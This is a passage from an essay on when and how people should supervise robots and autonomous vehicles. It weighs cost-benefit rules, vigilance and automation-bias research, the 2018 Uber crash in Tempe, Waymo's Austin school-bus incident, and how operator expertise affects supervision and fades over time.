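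Supervision can pass this test even when the robot is too dangerous to use. With the original figures and one error in 1,000 tasks, supervision averts an average of $600 of loss per task and costs about $120. But the errors that the supervisor misses still cost an average of $400 per task, so perhaps a person should keep doing the work.

### Choosing the form of supervision

Each form of supervision has its own catch rate, error rate and cost, so an operator can apply the rule to each and compare the results. Suppose the figures above describe continuous monitoring, and that on-call assistance catches only 30% of harmful errors because the robot doesn't detect the rest. Since the person acts less often, suppose wrongful interventions also fall to one task in 1,000 and the cost falls to $2. On-call assistance then breaks even at about one error in 25,000 tasks. Above about one error in 2,800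 tasks, continuous monitoring saves more. Between those two rates, on-call assistance is the better choice, although it catches half as many errors. As the robot improves, its operator should move to a lighter form of supervision well before ending supervision altogether.

Few operators have figures that good. Without them, operators can still narrow the choice considerably by considering whether an error can be reversed and how soon it causes harm. An error is "fast" here if the harm arrives before the supervisor can notice the error, decide what to do and act, which depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. One person interviewed by Smith and colleagues described a space mission with a signal delay of an hour or more and operations that last a few minutes, so everything the robot does is fast for a supervisor on Earth.

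| Harm | Example | Suitable supervision | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible and slow | A parcel goes into the wrong chute, hours before the truck leaves | Later review, or on-call assistance for labels the robot can't read | The robot carries on with other parcels |
| Reversible and fast | The arm crushes a replaceable parcel | Later review, to prevent repeats | The robot stops after a set number of failures |
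| Irreversible and slow | A surgical robot is ready to cut, and the patient is stable | Prior approval | The robot does not cut |
| Irreversible and fast | A child runs in front of a taxi | Limits set beforehand, then on-call assistance after a safe stop | The robot stays within its limits and remains stopped if that is safe |

The last column matters because supervisors are sometimes busy or out of contact. Sidaoui and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the robot should do when a request goes unanswered, based on how critical the help is. It might wait, ask again, work on another task, or treat silence after a certain time as approval or refusal. Treating silence as approval is reasonable for a parcel label, but for an incision it would defeat the purpose of asking.

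When harm is reversible and fast, later review does as much good as live supervision. Someone watching a robot arm can easily see it crush a box, but too late to save the box. If an engineer sets the arm to stop after three failures, the losses before the review stay small.

If the surgeon's patient starts to bleed while the robot waits for approval, delay will quickly cause harm, so the case moves to the bottom row of the table.

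The same change happens within a few seconds during an aircraft's take-off. If an engine fails on the runway below a speed called V1, the pilot should brake. If it fails at or above V1, the pilot should take off and return for an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, judge whether it is genuine, decide what to do and begin to stop.

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, uses a mathematical model to compare the expected losses after such an alert. In the model, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki and two colleagues also found in experiments that improving the cockpit display did not match the accuracy of switching authority in this way. The model covers one decision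 in one kind of aircraft, but it gives a good reason to reject the idea that a human should always make the final decision when lives are at stake.

V1 is a limit set beforehand. It depends partly on the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway, and people can calculate it before takeoff, while there is still time to think. A taxi might have a lower top speed on streets where children are about. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car at 12 mph needs about half the distance it needs at 17 mph. A picking arm could have a maximum force, and a surgical robot could have a boundary that its instrument can't cross.

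These fast, irreversible cases still need an expert to decide how fast a vehicle may go outside a school, or how close a needle may come to an artery. The expert does that work before the robot starts, and can return to it after a safe stop. Requiring someone to watch while the robot is working may be harmless, but it may also persuade people that the lower speed is unnecessary.

### Objections to the rule

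Nobody knows the error rate of a new robot, and the rule seems useless without it. Outsiders often can't work it out even for robots already in service. Senator Markey's office reports that all seven autonomous-vehicle companies it questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. That frequency would have given regulators a starting point for estimating *p*, though the two aren't the same, because many requests are routine.

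The regulator needs to know only which side of the break-even rate the robot is on, not its exact rate. It can assume the worse side while the evidence is poor. Machine-safety engineers already do something similar. Under the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, according to DGUV, designers generally assume that a hazardous event will occur, and may lower the required level by one letter only if they justify and document a lower probability. A company in the study by Smith and colleagues planned to rely heavily on human control in its first mission and use the data to give later robots more autonomy. Starting with supervision protects people while the operator collects evidence, though demonstrating a very low error rate takes a great many tasks.

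A robot with a supervisor may have a good accident record because the supervisor keeps catching its errors. DGUV similarly warns that a low number of accidents on comparable machines doesn't prove that their safeguards are stronger than necessary, and so can't justify weaker ones. The operator should count the errors that supervisors caught as well as those that did damage.

The cautious assumption can also lose money. If the robot in the example never made a harmful error, supervision would lose $120 per task, mostly through the supervisor's own mistakes. So an operator that wants credit for having a supervisor should have to show that the supervisor catches errors.

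The rule is harder to apply to rare catastrophes. Suppose an error would cost $1 billion and an engineer estimates its probability at 1 in 10 million tasks. With the other figures unchanged, supervision prevents an average loss of $60 per task but costs $120, so the rule doesn't justify it. If the true probability is 1 in a million, supervision prevents an average loss of $600 and is justified. A few thousand trouble-free tasks are too few to show which probability is right. An average also doesn't reflect how severe a single disaster would be for the town where it happened.

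A sensible response is to use the highest error rate that the evidence still allows instead of the best guess. When a loss would be unbearable, an operator can also ignore the average outcome and choose whatever makes the worst outcome least likely. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other alternatives to expected value. The catch rate still matters under any of these criteria, because a supervisor who can't detect a disaster doesn't make it less likely, and one who can abort the task might cause a disaster by doing so at the wrong moment. For catastrophes, the money for supervision may do more good if it is spent on a design that can't produce them.

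Some catastrophes are also the sum of many small errors. If a software fault makes every car in a fleet pass stopped school buses, *L*, the loss from leaving the first case unnoticed, should include the losses from all the later ones. This can be a reason to review incidents afterward, even when the review comes far too late to help in the first one.

Another objection is that the rule adds up everyone's gains and losses as though they belonged to one person. A robotaxi company may save $20 per trip by not having a supervisor, while the added risk falls on pedestrians who get none of the money. If the company counts only its own losses, it will also set *L* too low. An operator that paid for all the harm its robots did would have its own reason to hire a supervisor whenever the rule favoured one, so requiring supervision matters most when someone else bears the loss.

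Besides counting the pedestrians' injuries in full, a regulator could give extra weight to harm that people haven't agreed to risk. Tripling *L* in the original example lowers the break-even rate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 15,000. But any such weight is arbitrary, and a large enough saving for the company could still outweigh the weighted harm.

A ceiling on the risk to bystanders addresses the complaint better. Suppose human taxi drivers seriously injure a bystander once in a million trips, and the law forbids robots to exceed that rate. A robotaxi that injures two per million is above the ceiling. But at $1 million per injury, its rate is far below the break-even rate of 1 in 5,000, so the break-even rule alone would let it run unsupervised. To meet the ceiling, it would need a supervisor who catches at least half of those errors and causes no injuries by intervening. Catching 60% would reduce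 injuries to 0.8 per million trips, but catching 40% would reduce them only to 1.2, and the company would have to find another remedy or keep the robotaxi off those streets.

The decision rule can then be used to choose among the arrangements that meet the ceiling. Bystanders may also want a person in charge for reasons other than safety, such as having someone to hold responsible, and neither the ceiling nor the rule measures those reasons.

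## Can a supervisor catch the robot's errors in time?

The second premise in the argument for supervision is that an expert would notice a robot's error and correct it before it does harm. To do that, the supervisor must be paying attention, see the sign of trouble, understand it, decide what to do and act, all in the time available. If a supervisor succeeds at each of these five steps nine times in ten, they will catch about 59% of errors (0.9⁵) and miss about two in five, despite being good at every step.

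The step most likely to fail depends on the form of supervision. A safety driver will recognise a pedestrian at once, but only if the driver is watching the road. A surgeon who must approve a plan before the robot moves will look at the plan, but may misjudge it. A remote agent helping a stopped car knows where to look and usually has time to think, but sees the street only through the car's cameras.

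### Watching for rare errors

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to measure this and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). People watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each of the later ones.

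Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's watchers had no telephone to distract them and no other task, and the signal was easy to see if they were looking. They also got a signal every two or three minutes, while the supervisor of a good robot may wait weeks for an error.

People are more likely to miss things when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening airport baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

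A better robot is still safer in this case. If a robot errs in 50 of every 100 tasks and its supervisor misses 7% of the errors, 3.5 errors get through. If a better one errs in 1 of every 100 and its supervisor misses 30%, 0.3 get through. But the better robot's supervisor prevents only 0.7 errors per 100 tasks instead of 46.5, for the same wages.

Supervisors also catch fewer errors when they have other work to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people do part of a simulated flying task by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges for them. People caught about a third of the computer's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability rose and fell. People whose only job was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. The researchers call the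 weak monitoring complacency, but it can be a reasonable way to divide one's attention, since people look less often at something that has always worked. A supervisor has the same reason to check a robot less often after it has performed steadily for months.

### Losing track of what the machine is doing

A supervisor who is looking in the right place may still not understand the situation. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people solve navigation problems for a simulated car trip. The help they got from a computer ranged from none to full automation, in which the computer made the decisions. Then the computer failed, and everyone had to decide alone. People who had relied on full automation took longer to make their first decision than people who had worked without help. They had perceived the facts of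 the trip about as well as the others but understood them less well. This loss of understanding was smaller among people who had shared the decisions with the computer.

A supervisor who only watches the robot can lose track of the situation without noticing, because they aren't making decisions that depend on keeping up with it. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 studies that varied how much of a task the machine did. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues report in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that in these studies, more automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with poorer awareness of the situation and worse performance when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder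 it falls.

People also defer to machines, a tendency researchers call automation bias. They may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or follow the machine when it is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave two groups accurate gauges in a simulated flying task. One group also had an automated aid that pointed out most events but missed a few. That group responded to 59% of the events the aid missed, while the group without the aid responded to 97% of them. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, most people followed the aid.

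A robot's failure to warn of an error is dangerous because a supervisor who has come to expect warnings may take their absence as a sign that all is well.

### Do trained professionals do better?

Many of these experiments used students or other volunteers on simplified tasks. An employer could fairly reply that it hires professionals.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed realistic procedures with different amounts of help from a computer. Contrary to the prediction, their awareness of the situation improved as the computer did more. Automation had no effect on workload, and crews with more of it handled failures no worse. The paper advised designers to be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex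 work. An earlier paper by Jamieson and Skraaning, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, questioned whether the existing data could support design decisions in such workplaces.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The part that failed was a valve in the plant. The computer that helped the crew kept working, so nobody had to notice that the automation was wrong.
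- The test of awareness asked which readings mattered and never asked what the readings currently were.
- In their own ratings, the crews reported more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased.
- Only eight crews took part in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so the study could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

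The objection about the valve matters most here, because a supervisor's job is to notice when the robot itself has gone wrong, and the nuclear experiment did not test that. The experiment does show that a computer can take over much of a procedure without making a trained crew less alert, at least when the crew still has a plant to run. Wickens and colleagues concede that their 18 studies lacked real operators in complex settings, and leave the question open.

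Training probably helps most with understanding a fault and deciding what to do. A licensed crew knows what a stuck valve looks like on the instruments and has practised the response, whereas a newcomer has to work it out. There is less reason to think that training keeps anyone alert through a quiet shift. Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so simulator results may overstate how quickly they would notice a fault at 4 a.m. in the plant.

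Accident records support the same conclusion, but more weakly. The NTSB's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, cites aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship as evidence of automation complacency among professionals. However, accident records leave out the many times a ship's officer checked the chart and corrected the course.

### Seconds to take over

Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of how quickly people take control of an automated car. Most of the studies used simulators. The time was usually measured from a warning, or from the start of the danger, to the driver's first action. It averaged a little under three seconds, but the averages for particular groups and situations ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or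 tablet. They were faster when the danger was urgent, when the car warned them, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

Supervisors in ordinary service would typically be slower than these averages, because the participants knew they were in a study and many had just practised. Touching the brake is also only the start of a response, and a driver who grabs the wheel before understanding the scene may steer the wrong way. But an alert driver who is already watching a pedestrian may react in about one second, so three seconds is not a fixed human limit.

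At 45 mph, a car travels about 54 metres in 2.7 seconds. If a danger appears 30 metres ahead, a supervisor who takes that long to react can't help, so the car has to brake on its own. In the Santa Monica collision described earlier, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, too suddenly for any remote agent to brake in time. According to the company's account in The Star, the Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her.

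### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Shortly before 10 p.m., a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Uber relied almost entirely on this continuous monitoring in such an emergency.

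NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's sensors and a camera that faced the driver.

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
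| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and discards her past movement at each switch | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that is not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Is still suppressing braking | Looks up |
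| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Steering |
| 0.7 after | Is no longer in control | Brakes |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second suppression because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The software gave the driver no warning when the suppression began. If full automatic braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software was not designed to brake hard to make it less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency brake during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. The car's sensors provided some evidence of an object ahead for most of those 5.6 seconds, but the driver, the only person who could act on it, got no warning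 until a fifth of a second before the impact.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond to Herzberg, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and drivers in a curve don't usually look far outside their own lane. According to the NTSB, the driver had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve to stop short of her. Counting from when the software first detected her, the limit was 3.5 seconds.

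That margin is small. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving towards the site could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. Even so, a driver watching the road would have had a real chance of avoiding the crash, while Vasquez had almost no chance by the time she looked up.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Investigators found no sign of fatigue. She had finished a three-week training course, which covered pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving. Uber had given her a performance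 award a few months earlier.

Her managers could have known, because the camera that recorded her glances had been there all along, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. In the 11 months to February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones, and Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. About five months before the crash, Uber also removed the second person from its test cars, which let it put more cars on the road.

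The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors charged only the supervisor with a crime that reached a plea. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* dates the charge of negligent homicide to 15 September 2020 and notes that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three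 years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports. If she completed the probation, the felony could become a misdemeanour. (Whether a supervisor in her position deserves the blame is a question about responsibility, which a later section takes up.)

The crash doesn't clearly show that people can't monitor automation, though it is often cited as proof and the NTSB comes close to reading it that way. The NTSB calls long visual distraction a typical effect of complacency and writes that "humans are very poor at this task". But Mackworth's watchers missed signals while trying to see them, whereas Vasquez was watching television. An employer can forbid phones and check that drivers comply, and Uber forbade them but did little checking. The crash shows more clearly how the two problems reinforce each other. After 73 uneventful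 loops, a driver can look away for 26 seconds and nothing happens, so looking away comes to seem safe.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

The remote agent in Austin misjudged a school bus despite having several advantages over Vasquez. The car had already stopped, so the agent didn't have to prevent a collision within two seconds. The car's software had also sent a question, so the agent didn't need to notice anything unprompted.

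NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out the order of events. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo's software sent its remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the Waymo on its right. After a remote agent replied "No", the Waymo drove on, and the car behind it followed.

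The NTSB's preliminary findings don't explain the answer, and the agency had not yet determined a probable cause. The prompt combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could be an answer to either. An agent who saw a yellow bus between two flashes of its lights might also have answered differently from one who saw video of the whole stop. Traffic moving past the bus may also have made the signals look inactive. These are guesses, but an operator could test each one by showing other agents different versions of the same recording.

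Waymo's cars also made mistakes around school buses when no agent was involved. In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo with nobody aboard stopped for a bus and then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo attributed the earlier passes in Austin partly to a software fault that made cars slow or stop and then proceed. The school district counted five more passes in November, after a first software update, and asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, The Star reports. The January case followed the wider recall in December, and on 25 March another Waymo passed a bus in Austin while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

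Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates very roughly that Waymo's record at school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. If he is anywhere near right, a person should be able to help the robot with this kind of task. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Either would have been more reliable than one agent's reply to one question, though a safety driver would have brought back the problem Uber had in Tempe.

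As with Tesla's remote drivers, one mistake gives no rate, because incident reports leave out every question that an agent answered correctly.

### Can a supervisor make a better robot worse?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

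The average combines two opposite patterns. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI system alone 73%, and the two together 90%. People could tell when to accept the machine's advice if they were the better judges, but if the machine was better, they too often overruled it when it was right. MIT Sloan (2024), the researchers' business school, also emphasized that the combinations tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content.

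Supervision can make results worse when a robot becomes better at the task than its supervisor. Suppose a picking arm chooses a safe grip 99% of the time and its supervisor judges grips correctly 95% of the time. If the supervisor checks every grip and always has the last word, accuracy falls from 99% to 95%. The supervisor helps only by limiting interventions to grips that are likely to be wrong, which requires some knowledge of when the arm fails.

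There are good reasons not to apply the result to robots unchanged. In nearly all of the experiments, a person saw the machine's advice and then made the final decision in every case, whereas a safety driver acts in only a few. The experiments also mostly scored accuracy, which counts every mistake about the same. A supervisor who stops a taxi ten times for no reason and once for a child would score poorly on accuracy despite doing an excellent job. People at a screen also rarely have to cope with a moving machine, a shrinking amount of time or a sensor that misses what a person nearby could see.

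The result applies best to supervision that consists of decisions on a screen. The Austin agent looked at images and answered yes or no, much like the people who judged hotel reviews. A surgeon who approves a stitching plan from a display and a warehouse supervisor who reads a torn label make similar decisions. For these jobs, an operator should find out whether the person or the machine is better at the decision before choosing whose answer prevails. The older studies of vigilance and takeover are a better guide for continuous monitoring.

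Even with a real intervention, it can be hard to tell whether the supervisor helped. Before the Tempe crash, one of Uber's safety drivers took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, and hit a parked car. The NTSB counts this as a crash in which the test car was the striking vehicle, but only a simulation could show whether the software would have done better alone.

### Raising the catch rate

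The surest way to help a supervisor is to give them more time. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph instead of 45. If the supervisor takes 2.7 seconds to react and the car brakes as hard as police measured at the Tempe site, it needs about 77 metres to stop from 45 mph and about 37 metres from 25 mph. The lower speed shortens the stopping distance whether the supervisor is tired or alert.

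Warnings help too, if they come early enough. In the meta-analysis of takeover times, people responded faster after a warning. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the collision warning that Uber had disabled would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, while the self-driving software gave its alert only 0.2 seconds before. The Volvo's emergency brake did better than any warning, preventing the collision without the driver's help in 17 of 20 simulated variations of Herzberg's movements and cutting the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed perfect sensors, but in independent tests on a closed course in Britain, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed greatly. For fast errors, then, a second machine may be a better supervisor than a person. But people learn to ignore its warnings if most of them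 are false alarms.

A camera can check whether a safety driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver is thinking about it. Uber later installed one that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a manager. The NTSB thought that this and the return of a second person began to address the weaknesses in oversight, but it reports no measurement of how much either improved attention. The case for the camera is still strong, because it would have reacted to the 26.5-second glance, more than 20 minutes before the crash.

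Two supervisors who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their lapses were unrelated. In practice a second supervisor adds less than that, because both may be bored at the same time and each may assume that the other is watching. When Uber resumed testing, it had the passenger-seat observer record events, which meant the driver didn't have to look at the tablet. This may have helped more than having a second person watch the road.

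Mackworth later found that people avoided most of the decline in detection when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. After the crash, Uber required a break after two hours in the driver's seat and allowed a maximum of four hours per shift. This was an improvement on its old limit of ten hours' driving, but people in the clock test were already missing more signals after 30 minutes. Giving the task back to the supervisor for a while can also help. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people who did an automated task themselves for ten minutes in the middle of a session caught more failures afterwards. A warehouse technician could pick parcels by hand for ten minutes every hour. But a surgeon should not take over partway through an operation to stay alert if the patient would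 do better with the robot.

For on-call assistance, companies need to design the questions that agents get. Instead of asking whether a vehicle is a school bus with active signals, the car could ask two questions: whether it is a school bus, and whether its lights are flashing or its stop arms are out. The agent could also get a few seconds of video and the option to answer "can't tell". The car could also require a second agent to agree before it passes anything that might be a school bus. This would delay the car by perhaps a minute, but a wrong "No" could kill a child. No trial has shown how many errors these changes would prevent, but a company could run one in a week with recordings from its own cars.

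Recordings can also keep supervisors in practice. In follow-up experiments on rare targets, Wolfe and his colleagues found that people missed fewer of them after short bursts of searching in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the pictures that baggage screeners see. A robotaxi company could add recordings of past errors to its agents' queue of questions, with no car waiting for the answers. The agents would get regular practice at errors that the cars now rarely make, and the company could count how many planted questions they get wrong, since it knows the right answers. Safety drivers would need a simulator, because testing them with real pedestrians would be too dangerous.

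## What a supervisor needs to know

An alert supervisor with plenty of time can still make the wrong decision because they don't know enough. Employers often respond by asking for an "expert", but the word covers three kinds of knowledge that people usually pick up in different jobs. Task expertise is knowledge of the work itself, such as a surgeon's knowledge of tissue or a driver's of traffic. Robot expertise is knowledge of how the machine fails, what its display means and what its buttons do. Place expertise is knowledge of the local rules, the layout and the people.

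### Three people and a smoking parcel

Suppose the arm in the parcel cell picks up a box that is starting to smoke. A former picker sees the label for lithium batteries, knows that a damaged battery can burst into flame, and presses the stop button. But this arm holds parcels by suction, and the button cuts power to the vacuum pump, so the box drops back among the other parcels. The technician who maintains the arm would have used the control panel to set the box down on bare floor before stopping the arm. But the technician has often seen dust puff out of old boxes, and might have mistaken the smoke for dust. The security guard can't read the label or work the panel, but only the guard knows that the nearest fire door sticks and that a truck driver is asleep just outside it.

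Supervising a robotaxi takes the same mixture of knowledge, and a driving licence certifies only expertise in the task. An excellent driver who didn't know that Uber's software suppressed braking for a second in an emergency might have waited for the car to brake. A remote agent a thousand miles away may understand both the car and the traffic code but not know that one street closes every Saturday for a market.

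Few people have all three kinds of knowledge, and a rule need not require one person to have them all. A surgeon can approve a stitching plan while an engineer in the room watches for faults in the robot. This works if the two can talk before harm occurs. When an error leaves only seconds to act, the person at the button has to know everything needed to decide whether to press it.

### Does it help to know the robot?

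Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested how people with different amounts of experience supervise the same robot in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. They recruited 27 staff and PhD students from their own institutions, Monash University and the Australian science agency CSIRO. Eleven were novices, 11 knew something about AI and robotics but had never used the study's simulator, and five were experienced, with one to five years of using it.

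Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels, where it was supposed to cover as much ground as possible in a limited time. They could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements beforehand, so everyone saw the same run until they intervened. Intervening stopped the simulation, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered with that waypoint.

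The researchers had built a failure into each tunnel, such as a narrow passage where the robot got stuck. Novices usually intervened at an obvious sign of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall. Intermediate and experienced participants waited until closer to the failure point. One of them gave the robot 10 to 20 seconds against a wall because it sometimes freed itself.

The forward simulations are better evidence of who was right than timing alone, since an early rescue might save time. In the simulations, the robot covered more ground after help from experienced or intermediate participants than it did alone. Help from novices did not significantly improve its performance, and some novices made it do worse. The experienced participants also tended to point the robot away from trouble, while in one tunnel the others steered it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty.

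In the third tunnel, the robot covered more ground alone than with human help. It had no serious difficulty until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected the mistake.

Under the decision rule given earlier, an employer who hired these novices would pay wages for roughly no benefit. Asking the novices how confident they were would not have screened them out. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates only 4.2, although the intermediates' interventions worked much better than the novices'.

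Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. This preference looked stronger among novices, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant. If the robot asked for help, a novice would know when to step in, but not where to send the robot. The robot also wouldn't ask for help with a mistake like the one in the third tunnel if it didn't detect the mistake.

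The study had only five experienced participants, too few to say much about experts in general. The researchers also sorted participants into groups after the sessions, based on their own accounts of their experience. They appear to have treated the 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The sessions also took place in a simulator, where nobody was in danger and waiting to see whether a robot would free itself took only a little time. If a real robot has stopped on a railway crossing, someone could die during that wait.

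The study is mostly about expertise with robots, since the tunnels were new to all the participants and they didn't need to know how to rescue anyone. The study supports training supervisors on the particular machine they will supervise, but it can't show whether a surgeon or a robot engineer would be better at supervising a robot during surgery.

### How expertise fades

A supervisor who starts with the right knowledge may lose it, because the robot now does the task and the supervisor no longer practices it. Some of the most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many clinics use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The software only assists, so if it weakens the doctor's skills, a robot that did the whole examination might weaken them more.

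In August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of how well doctors in Poland did colonoscopies without AI after getting used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (Hospital + Healthcare, 2025) reports that the study covered more than 1,400 of these colonoscopies and that the doctors were experienced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% after, a fall of about a fifth. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and exposure to AI still predicted a lower rate after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

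This study was observational, a limit that the researchers emphasised, according to Scimex. It had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so something else that changed over those months could have caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, especially if doctors chose which patients to examine with the software. Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the clinics' total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired.

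Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. According to Rogelberg (2025), Romańczyk speculated that over-reliance was part of the explanation. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search the screen less carefully without them. Such a doctor might recover within days, but one who could no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining. The study can't show which explanation is right.

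Patients may still be better off overall, because many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with the software on. The loss matters when the software is off or wrong, which is when a supervisor has to be good at the task.

Pilots have faced this problem for longer. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with some or all of the automation off. The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill, even those who seldom flew manually. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If the same is true of other work, it is a problem for supervision, which consists largely of such judgements.

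All these people had learned the task before a machine began to help, but their successors may never learn it. Matthew Beane spent two years observing surgical training in American hospitals for *Shadow Learning* (2019). In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs an assistant, so the trainee holds tissue aside, then stitches, and gradually does more of the operation. With a console robot, one surgeon can do nearly everything alone, and many of the trainees Beane observed mostly watched.

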